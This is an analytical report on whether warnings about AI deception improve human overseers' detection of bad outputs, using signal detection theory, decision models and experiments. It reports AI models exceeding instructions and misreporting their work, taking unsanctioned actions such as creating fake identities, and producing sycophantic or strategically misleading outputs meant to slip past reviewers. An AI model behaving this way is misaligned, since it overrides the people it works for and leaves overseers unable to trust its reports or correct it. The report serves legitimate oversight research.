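# Do warnings that an AI may deceive improve human oversight?

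## What a warning to an overseer is, and what would count as success

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. A radiologist reads an AI-drafted scan report and corrects it before it reaches the patient's file. A recruiter reviews the scores a hiring program has given to applicants. Programmers review code written by an AI agent, and paid annotators grade chatbot answers that the developer can then use in further training. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at keeping the risks of an AI system within bounds. Their definition also covers developers who watch for a slow decline in a system's performance and compliance officers who enforce rules. Here, "overseer" means only a person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's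 output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Overseers often get a warning along with the work they review. It may be a small-print notice under a chat window that the system can make mistakes, a paragraph in an annotator's instructions, or, in some experiments, a statement that the researchers have told the AI to mislead. These warnings are meant to make overseers look harder and catch more bad outputs. But a warned overseer may just reject more of everything, so that good work is lost, perhaps for little gain. Telling these two results apart requires care in defining what the warning is about and what to measure afterwards.

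### Honest error, sycophancy and deception

An AI can give the same false answer for different reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack the relevant facts and have generated a plausible sentence from patterns in its training data. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with a user who seems to believe in the supplement, because training on human ratings rewarded agreement over accuracy. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that a favourable belief about the supplement would serve.

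The model that lacks the facts has made an honest error, which researchers usually call a hallucination if the model made up the content. The model that goes along with the user shows sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. From here on, deception means output that tends to produce false beliefs because this serves an aim the system was given or has learned. This definition makes no claim about consciousness or about intent in the human sense. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), similarly calls a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the system's own, the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the system some actual or potential gain. A hallucination fails this test because the system gains nothing from it.

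Researchers use "deception" in different senses. Shi and colleagues apply it to any output that systematically misleads, and keep "strategic deception" for the goal-directed kind. The narrower sense suits this question better, since a warning that an AI may deceive is a claim about what its outputs are for. Sycophancy is a borderline case. Shi and colleagues treat most of it as a by-product of training, but a model that agreed with its raters in order to earn good ratings would be deceiving them, even though its words would be the same. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to look beyond the output. They can change the incentives and see whether the behaviour changes, read the model's written reasoning, or probe its internal states.

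Even when two outputs are equally false, the cause matters to an overseer, partly because it affects how hard the fault is to find. Honest errors occur where the system's knowledge is thin, and nothing selects them for being hard to spot. If a system produces misleading outputs because of their effect on the reader, the ones that work will tend to look fine. They need not even contain a false statement. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission (leaving out a relevant truth) and from what they call pragmatic distortion, in which every statement is true but the framing misleads. Of the 50 benchmarks for deceptive output they reviewed, all test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on distortion. An overseer who looks only for false sentences can find every sentence correct and still approve an output that misleads.

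In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after tests found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Inaccurate accounts of finished work are especially difficult for oversight because a reviewer often relies on the agent's own summary and cannot tell from it whether a wrong statement is an honest error or a deception.

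### General and specific warnings

A general warning is a statement that a system may err or mislead, without details of where or how. In the experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the people judging a model's answers knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is about as general as a warning can be. A specific warning names the kind of failure, the system's aim, or the doubtful output.

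Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a general warning and a specific one before political conversations with a chatbot. The general warning told participants that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The specific warning added which side the researchers had instructed this AI to argue. A warning about deception can therefore mention motives and manipulation in strong terms and still be general, leaving the overseer with no idea whether the output on the screen is affected.

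Specific warnings also vary widely. They can identify a kind of failure ("This model tends to agree with whatever the user has said"), an aim ("This assistant earns a commission if you buy"), or one place in one output ("Check the figure in the third paragraph"). Only the last gives the overseer evidence about a single item without further work. The first two describe what to look for, and their usefulness depends on whether the overseer can find it.

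### Automation bias and scalable oversight

The usual reason for warning overseers is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the standard definition from aviation research, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not raise it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice. In the study, 260 people chose job applicants with the help of a hiring algorithm, and some of them were given scores that were biased against certain applicants. About 60% of the people who saw biased scores had not noticed the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly.

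Professional training gives only limited protection. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its reliability over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to judge each recording before they saw the advice, and those unaided judgments did not get significantly worse. The decline appeared in the judgments they made after seeing the advice.

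People can also make the opposite mistake of relying on a system too little when relying on it more would give better results. Automation researchers call this disuse, and a warning against automation bias could easily cause it.

The problem gets harder when the overseer knows less than the system. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. Recchia and colleagues describe a setting in which a weaker but trusted judge has to evaluate a stronger model that people don't yet have good reason to trust. There would be little need for a special method if the judge could check the answer independently. A judge who believes the model is better informed also has a reason to defer to it. Researchers test arrangements such as debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge, and consultancy, in which a single expert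 argues for an answer that may be false. The judges usually know that they may be hearing a case for a falsehood, so these tests are relevant here even when they weren't designed to study warnings.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an overseer reviews a batch of outputs, some of them bad, and flags the ones that seem bad. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer flags. Bad outputs that the overseer doesn't flag are misses. A warning can change both rates at once, so it is useful to look at how they change together.

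Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on perception, is a way to answer it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for the oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer. Bad outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some good outputs look odd and some bad ones look fine. The overseer picks a threshold of suspicion and flags every output above it. Performance depends on how much more suspicious bad outputs seem than good ones, and on the threshold the overseer picks.

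Sensitivity, written d', measures the distance:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The criterion, written c, measures the position of the threshold:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d' of zero means that the overseer cannot tell bad outputs from good ones, and a d' of 2 means that the overseer's average impressions of the two lie two standard deviations apart. When c is zero, the threshold for flagging sits midway between those averages. A positive c means that the overseer requires a good deal of evidence before flagging, and a lower c means more flags, both correct and false. The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad outputs follow normal curves of equal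 spread, which is only roughly true. They also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers apply a small correction in those cases.

The worry about warnings is that they may produce blanket distrust, which lowers the overseer's criterion for rejecting outputs without raising sensitivity. The overseer would then catch more bad outputs but also reject more good ones, and would be no better at telling them apart.

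### One hundred outputs

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are bad, a base rate of 20%. An unwarned reviewer flags 10 of the bad outputs and 8 of the 80 good ones. The hit rate is 0.50 and the false alarm rate is 0.10, which gives a d' of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28.

If a warning leads to blanket distrust, the reviewer might flag 15 of the bad outputs, more than without the warning, but also 22 of the good ones. The hit rate is then 0.75, the false alarm rate is 0.275, and d' is 1.27. Apart from rounding, this reviewer discriminates as well as the unwarned one and has only moved the threshold for flagging. If a better warning led the reviewer to flag 15 bad outputs and still only 8 good ones, d' would rise to 1.96.

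The value of these results depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The last two columns of the table show the total losses, counting each false alarm as one unit. A miss counts as one unit in the first of those columns and ten in the second.

| Reviewer | Bad flagged (of 20) | Good flagged (of 80) | d' | c | Loss, equal costs | Loss, miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
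| Unwarned | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 18 | 108 |
| Blanket distrust | 15 | 22 | 1.27 | −0.04 | 27 | 72 |
| Better discrimination | 15 | 8 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 13 | 58 |

When misses and false alarms count equally, blanket distrust raises the loss from 18 to 27. When misses count much more heavily, it lowers the loss from 108 to 72. Whether a warning that produces this distrust is a good idea therefore depends on the workplace. The distrustful reviewer avoids five misses but raises fourteen extra false alarms, so the two reviewers break even when a miss counts 2.8 times as much as a false alarm. Decision theory addresses where a reviewer should set the threshold, given these weights and the base rate. Compared with each of these two, a reviewer with better discrimination makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, and so has a lower loss however the errors are weighted.

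Without a reviewer, accepting all 100 outputs would give a loss of 20 if both kinds of error count equally. The unwarned reviewer improves on this by only two units, and the distrustful reviewer does worse. If each miss counts as ten units, rejecting all 100 outputs unread would give a loss of 80, less than the unwarned reviewer's 108. So a warning can improve on the unwarned reviewer and still leave a process that is barely worth running. Recchia and colleagues similarly say that oversight methods in general should do better than simply deferring to the model. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that success could mean either that people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least that they do no worse than people without it.

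The relative harm of false alarms and misses depends on the setting. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that when an AI system checks pills in a pharmacy, a false alarm may mean a minor disruption, while a miss may mean that a patient gets the wrong medicine. When an annotator's grades are used to train a model, false alarms also do lasting damage, because rejecting a good answer trains the model away from giving it.

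A fall in c after a warning can reflect better discrimination rather than blanket distrust, so it has to be read alongside d' or the rates at which the reviewer flags good and bad outputs. In the table, the reviewer with better discrimination has a lower c than the unwarned reviewer (0.30 against 0.64) but flags no more good outputs. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between good and bad outputs, and the midpoint moves when the two become easier to tell apart.

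### Measures that leave out one kind of mistake

Much of the research on warnings reports something other than these two rates.

Many tests plant errors and count how many people find. On that measure the distrustful reviewer and the discriminating reviewer get the same score, 15 out of 20, and a reviewer who flagged everything would get full marks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how badly such a test can mislead, although their overseers were language models and not people. Five models judged whether an assistant's restaurant recommendations met a user's stated criteria. All five had the instruction that the assistant is sometimes wrong, which amounts to a general warning that never varied. What did vary was how elaborately the assistant described its own checking. The hit rate stayed between 99.3% and 100% throughout. But in the most susceptible model the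 share of correct recommendations it rejected went from 58% to 96% as the description grew more detailed. Anyone who had looked only at the planted errors would have called it a nearly perfect overseer. The extra rejections bought nothing, because there were hardly any errors left to catch. (The two frontier models in the study barely changed, so this is no general law about AI overseers.)

Overall accuracy also counts decisions about good outputs. The three reviewers in the example get 82%, 73% and 87% of their decisions right. But accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, however much harm each does in practice, and it can stay the same while the kinds of mistake change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, with various forms of AI help or none. Accuracy did not differ significantly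 between the groups. Yet people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than in the group without help. The criterion in this experiment concerns the word puzzle rather than the flagging of AI outputs, but in oversight too, two groups can be equally accurate and err in different directions.

Trust ratings are even less direct evidence of better oversight. Trust might fall because a warning has made someone distrust the system in general, or because the person has caught it in several real errors, and the rating would be the same either way. Ratings also don't follow a system's performance closely. In the heart-sound experiment, the average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03 while the system went from 90% reliable to always wrong, and only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that it had got worse. What people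 report about a system can also differ from what they do with its output, and an overseer's job is to act on the output. In the hiring experiment, participants with the biased algorithm changed more of its scores than the comparison group did, although most of them had not noticed any bias.

Attitude change, the standard measure in research on persuasion, does not show whether a person judged an argument well. Across Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, with 3,208 participants, warnings cut the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about 48%, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly. This is good evidence that a short warning changes how people respond to an AI that is trying to persuade them. But the researchers instructed the AI to persuade in every conversation. Because no participant talked to a model that was giving a fair summary of the evidence, the experiments could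 not measure how often warned people reject good output by mistake, which is the false alarm rate. The political questions also lacked agreed right answers, so the attitude scale could not distinguish a participant who saw through a slanted argument from one who ignored a sound one. Orchinik and Rand call for work on making people more discerning rather than generally more sceptical.

Measuring both rates requires knowing which outputs were bad. This is easy in a laboratory, where researchers plant the errors themselves, but may be very hard in a workplace. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews, where the provider may have set its own standard of fairness and it is unclear whether the overseer must adopt it. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether an override was a hit or a false alarm. Workplace records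 may well show how often people overrode a system before and after a warning, but a rise in overrides could reflect either blanket distrust or an improved ability to find bad outputs.

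## What decision theory predicts a warning can do

Decision theory predicts how a perfectly rational overseer would respond to a warning. Real overseers are less rational, but the prediction shows which facts about the overseer and the system matter.

The overseer starts with a belief about how often outputs are bad, called the prior, and then reads the output in hand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

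odds that this output is bad = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the believed share of bad outputs. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the output. If 30% of bad reports contain an odd-looking citation and only 5% of good reports do, such a citation has a likelihood ratio of 6.

A general warning applies equally to everything the system produces, so it can raise p but gives no information about which outputs are bad. If a warning raises p from 10% to 30%, the odds of being bad rise by a factor of about 3.9 for every output, and the ranking of outputs from most to least suspicious stays the same.

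### When to flag

The overseer minimises the expected loss by flagging when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

A higher p lowers the right-hand side, so the overseer flags on weaker evidence. If impressions follow the normal curves described earlier, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d' (*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives this formula). By raising p, the warning lowers c but does not change d'.

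Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a warning raises p from 10% to 30%. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.28, like the unwarned reviewer in the earlier example, the best c then falls from 1.72 to 0.66. The hit rate rises from 14% to 49%, and the false alarm rate from 1% to 10%. If 30% of outputs really are bad, the warning cuts mistakes per 100 outputs from about 26 to 22. But if the true share is 10%, mistakes rise from about 9 to 14. A general warning can therefore be useful without improving discrimination, provided it brings the overseer's belief closer to the true base rate.

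*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little overall from the loss from failing to tell when its advice is better than one's own judgment. A general warning that doesn't lead to further checking can reduce only the first loss, and whether it does depends on how good the AI is. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI each give an answer, and the person decides whether to switch when they disagree. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. If the person takes 80% of the AI's good advice and 50% of its bad advice, they end up right 88% of the time. If a warning makes them take only 50% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, without changing how well they tell the two apart, their accuracy falls to 82%. With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, the same warning raises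 their accuracy from 70% to 73%.

An alert about a particular output works differently because it gives the overseer new evidence about that output, which can raise the overseer's d'. If an alert goes off for 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, it multiplies the odds of a fault by four when it sounds and divides them by four when it stays silent. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes a person who uses one threshold after an alert and another when there is none.

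In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that people moved their criterion less than the rule requires. The 319 participants judged which of two squares contained more dots. When a cue beforehand indicated that the left side was three times as likely to be correct, the median c was 0.58, while the best value given that information was 0.76. When a correct answer on the left instead earned three times as many points, the median c was only 0.19, while the best value was 0.69. Participants thus responded more fully to a stated probability than to a stated payoff. Their sensitivity also fell under both kinds of cue, which the researchers attribute, based on their model, to a shifted criterion varying from trial to trial. A general warning might therefore make discrimination slightly worse. However, the cues in this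 experiment changed from trial to trial, and an overseer under a constant warning may find it easier to hold a steady criterion.

People also find it hard to ignore worthless impressions. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reports memory experiments in which participants had little or nothing to remember and good reason to avoid one kind of error. In the first experiment, they still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after each trial. An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones should consider only the base rate and how bad each kind of error would be, but these results suggest that many would keep trusting how the output looks.

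### When to check

A general warning can raise d' only by making the overseer gather more evidence, for example by opening a cited source, rerunning some code or recalculating a total.

Suppose a check costs k and finds a fault, if there is one, with probability q, and a missed fault causes a loss of L. An overseer who would otherwise accept the output should check it when

p × q × L > k

With L = 100, q = 0.6 and k = 3, the threshold is p = 0.05. At p = 2%, a check saves 1.2 on average, which is less than k. At 10%, it saves 6, which is more than k. A warning that raises the overseer's estimate of p from 2% to 10% therefore triggers checks. If the checks never condemn a good output, and find faults equally well whether or not the output looked suspicious, they raise the earlier reviewer's hit rate from 0.50 to 0.80 and d' from 1.28 to 2.12, with no extra false alarms.

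An overseer who believes that 10% of outputs are bad is already checking. If only one check is available, a warning that raises this belief to 30% adds rejections but no further checks. After a clean check, an overseer who started at 10% puts the chance of a remaining fault at about 4%. One who started at 30% puts it at about 15%, and so will reject more outputs that have passed the check.

Such a warning can even lead an overseer to stop checking. The table shows the expected loss per output if rejecting a good one incurs a loss of 20 and the overseer has no other evidence.

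| Believed share of bad outputs | Accept unread | Check once | Reject unread | Check up to twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |

An overseer who believes 30% and has only one check does best to reject every output without reading it. The last column adds a second, equally good and independent check for outputs that pass the first. At 30%, using both checks becomes the best choice, so a stronger warning can still improve discrimination if the overseer has another way to look for faults.

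These predictions depend on checks being informative. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a detailed record of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. New displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also justify relying on the agent too much. At these costs, if q is 0.05 instead of 0.6, checking is worthwhile only when the overseer believes that more than 60% of outputs are bad. If q is below 0.03, checking is never worthwhile.

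An overseer who takes a warning about deception seriously should raise p, the probability of a fault, but also lower q, the probability that a check catches it, because deceptive outputs tend to be harder to catch than honest errors. If p rises from 2% to 10% but q drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the expected saving from a check falls from 1.2 to 1.0. A rational overseer would then check no more than before, despite believing that faults are five times as common.

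Estimating q is also hard. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that tests with planted errors measure only how well people find planted errors. It recommends testing people on cases they haven't seen before and that independent reviewers have judged. It also treats fault detection as an ability that depends on practice and training. A warning itself provides neither, although the checks it prompts may give some practice.

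The stakes in the rule are also the overseer's own. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per item loses time by checking and may lose little when a fault gets through. If the annotator's loss from a missed fault is 5 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 100%, and no warning makes checking worthwhile. The employer would have to change the pay or the time allowed.

### Users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic

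In a long conversation, a user may get all the relevant evidence through the chatbot, with nothing independent to check it against. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to a perfectly rational user in this position.

In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at even odds. In fact they are safe. Each round has four steps:

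1. The user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two items of news. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the view the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
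4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A user who knows nothing about sycophancy treats every reply as an honest random draw. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so twelve more replies for danger than for safety make her over 99% confident that they are. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a spiral.

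Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. A random news item supports the false view 40% of the time, but at least one of two random items does so 64% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that makes only true statements can therefore support a user's false view in 64% of the rounds in which she voices it.

Chandra and colleagues modelled a warning by giving the user full knowledge of how sycophantic replies work, but not how often the chatbot gives them. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth together. If the replies keep agreeing with her, she infers that sycophancy is common and discounts them. The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic.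 Spirals became less common at 60% and above because the sycophancy was easier to detect. A truthful sycophant caused more spirals in this informed user than one that invented claims, and the increase over an impartial chatbot was significant from 20% sycophancy upwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth-telling is harder to detect statistically.

Selected truths are still evidence, so an informed user can't simply ignore them. Suppose she knows that the chatbot is truthful and always sycophantic. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can find a supporting item 84% of the time if she is right and 64% of the time if she is wrong. A supporting reply should therefore make her slightly more confident in her view, and an unlucky run of them can make her much more confident even if she is wrong.

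The remaining harm is small for each ideal user. If she starts at even odds and has the right model of the chatbot, Bayes' rule limits her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in the falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters when so many people use chatbots. They also describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that holds only if people consult nothing besides the chatbot, and a real user could ask a doctor.

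Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed a user who has had no warning. The user picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to her current belief in it, and the chatbot generates examples that would be likely if that hypothesis were true. She takes them for independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses she might pick and the examples she might see, her beliefs do not change, so users as a group get no closer to the truth. But each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis she happened to pick, because she keeps seeing examples that fit it. In this model, knowing that the examples came from her own hypothesis would prevent the false confidence, because she would then learn nothing from them.

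Their experiment shows how strong the effect can be without that understanding. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot supplied further sequences. Of the people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Of those who got random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The chatbot's examples fitted the true rule, so a participant who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

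*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people who do know about the selection correct for it. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly numbers on the side they had guessed. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

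In one round, the first number was 130, and people who guessed "above" then saw three more numbers: 130, 150 and 70. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, giving an estimate of about 103. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 120. On a scale where 0 means correctly allowing for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them, the selection moved people's estimates by roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Many participants made either the full correction or none. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see reduced this neglect by about half.

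Enke's result weakens the assumption that informed users update correctly, since these participants knew the exact rule and many still failed to apply it. It also suggests that a warning can do something the ideal model has no place for, which is to bring known information to mind at the moment of decision. The reminder that worked named the kind of evidence that was missing. Nothing in the experiment shows that a general statement about unreliability would have done the same. (Later experiments put sycophancy labels on chatbots themselves.)

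### A deceiver that adapts

So far we have assumed that the share of bad outputs does not depend on what the overseer does. But a deceiver that learns from its overseer may change its behaviour when the overseer becomes suspicious.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a solver, which gains from getting a wrong answer accepted, and an auditor, who chooses whether to inspect answers. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If false alarms carry no penalty, the share equals the cost of an audit divided by the reward for catching a fault, which has the same form as the checking threshold k/(qL), 5% with the numbers above. If the share were higher, the auditor would always check and the solver would stop misbehaving. If it were lower, checking would not be worthwhile, and the solver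 could misbehave freely.

A warning doesn't change k, q or L, so it can't permanently lower the share of bad answers in this game. Halving the effort each check takes would lower it from 5% to 2.5%. Harsher penalties for the solver mean the auditor needs to check less often, but they don't change the equilibrium share of bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues also show that the equilibrium is unstable in general, so real behaviour might fluctuate around it, and a warning could have a temporary effect.

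An overseer who can commit to a checking schedule is in a stronger position. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector with a limited number of inspections commits in advance to a random pattern, and the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

Better detection can also fail to help. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a sender who always wants the receiver to say yes and a receiver who should say yes only when the case is good. Suppose one case in three is good, and the receiver says yes whenever a case is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without lie detection, the sender's best policy is to call every good case good and half of the bad cases good too. If the receiver can detect a quarter of all lies, the sender responds by calling two thirds of the bad cases good. The receiver catches a quarter of these lies, so half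 of the bad cases still get through, as before. With these numbers, the receiver gains nothing until the detection rate passes 50%.

Suspicion alone does better in the same model. Suppose a warning makes the receiver believe that only one case in four is good, and the sender knows this. To keep getting a yes, the sender can now lie about only a third of the bad cases instead of half. The receiver accepts fewer bad cases and still accepts every good one, even though the warning was too pessimistic. In this case a general warning works by changing the deceiver's behaviour, without the overseer having to get better at spotting faults, so it would not reduce honest errors in the same way.

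In other models too, a detector's effect on lying depends on its accuracy and how it is tuned. In *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, more accurate detection increases lying when the detector catches few lies and decreases it when the detector catches many. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) proves that detectors tuned for a high hit rate encourage more honesty than detectors tuned for few false alarms, which gives some support to a suspicious criterion against a strategic opponent. The deceiver may also switch to something the overseer doesn't check. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), where inspecting a claim is costly, some senders make vague claims that the receiver never inspects.

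Min and Ederer's result rests on strong assumptions. In their main model, the sender commits to a policy, knows how good the detection is, and loses only the receiver's belief when caught. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler tested a similar game with 240 students and flagged 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of false messages. The senders did not lie more as fact-checking increased, so fact-checking helped the receivers after all. Samad and Rentschler think the senders may have disliked lying, or may not have expected the receivers to reason so well. An AI system trained to win approval may not dislike lying.

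How far an AI adapts also depends on whether it is still learning from its overseers. A model whose training has finished won't change its general policy because one reviewer has become more suspicious. But if annotators' grades feed into training, the training will reinforce whatever gets past them. Warning those annotators could teach the model to be more honest, or to produce faults that even a warned annotator misses. Which happens depends largely on how good the annotators' checks are.

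## Experiments with automated aids that sometimes fail

Psychologists have been testing warnings about automated aids since at least the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and control rooms and later with AI systems. The aids in these experiments have no aims of their own and fail because the researchers programmed them to, usually with the correct information elsewhere on the screen. These are fairly easy conditions for a warning to help, since a person who checks can usually find the fault.

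### How often people follow a faulty aid

In a research project for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students operate a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. In the first experiment reported in Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students each dealt with 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers gave these students a general warning that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and map, which they could use to check the aid, were always right.

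The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. They estimated that the aid announced 81% of events on average, when it actually announced 94%. Their p in the checking rule was therefore already too high, but they still didn't check the instruments.

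Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. At the 88 events the aid handled properly, students with it responded correctly 83 times and students without it 72 times. Ignoring the aid entirely would have protected students from its errors, but they would have made more mistakes overall.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead radiologists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and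 19.8% when it was wrong. Readers with moderate experience scored 81.3% and 24.8% in the same two situations, and those with the most experience scored 82.3% and 45.5%.

The higher figures come from mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have helped readers and so account for part of the gap. Sánchez also points out that the researchers had made up the suggestions, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A smaller experiment in the same review did test readers without AI prompts as well as with them. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both ways. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI.

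A radiologist who responded to such figures by ignoring AI altogether would probably miss cancers too. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000.

### Being told about failures and meeting them

Skitka's second experiment, which her team published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, tested several ways of putting people on their guard. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all of them knew that the aid was imperfect. One group heard that they could check its instructions against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group also had to check, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. (The EU's AI Act similarly wants overseers to be aware of automation bias.)

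Students who were told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they had to check followed 3.31, and those taught about automation bias followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. But training did not change the number of events people missed when the aid was silent, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or having a second crew member had no effect on either kind of error.

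The difference is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check at a definite moment. When the aid fails to report an event, nothing prompts a check, and people can catch the event only by watching all the instruments all the time. Skitka's report gives no figures for how the three groups responded to correct instructions, so the improvement could have come from closer checking or from a general reluctance to follow the aid.

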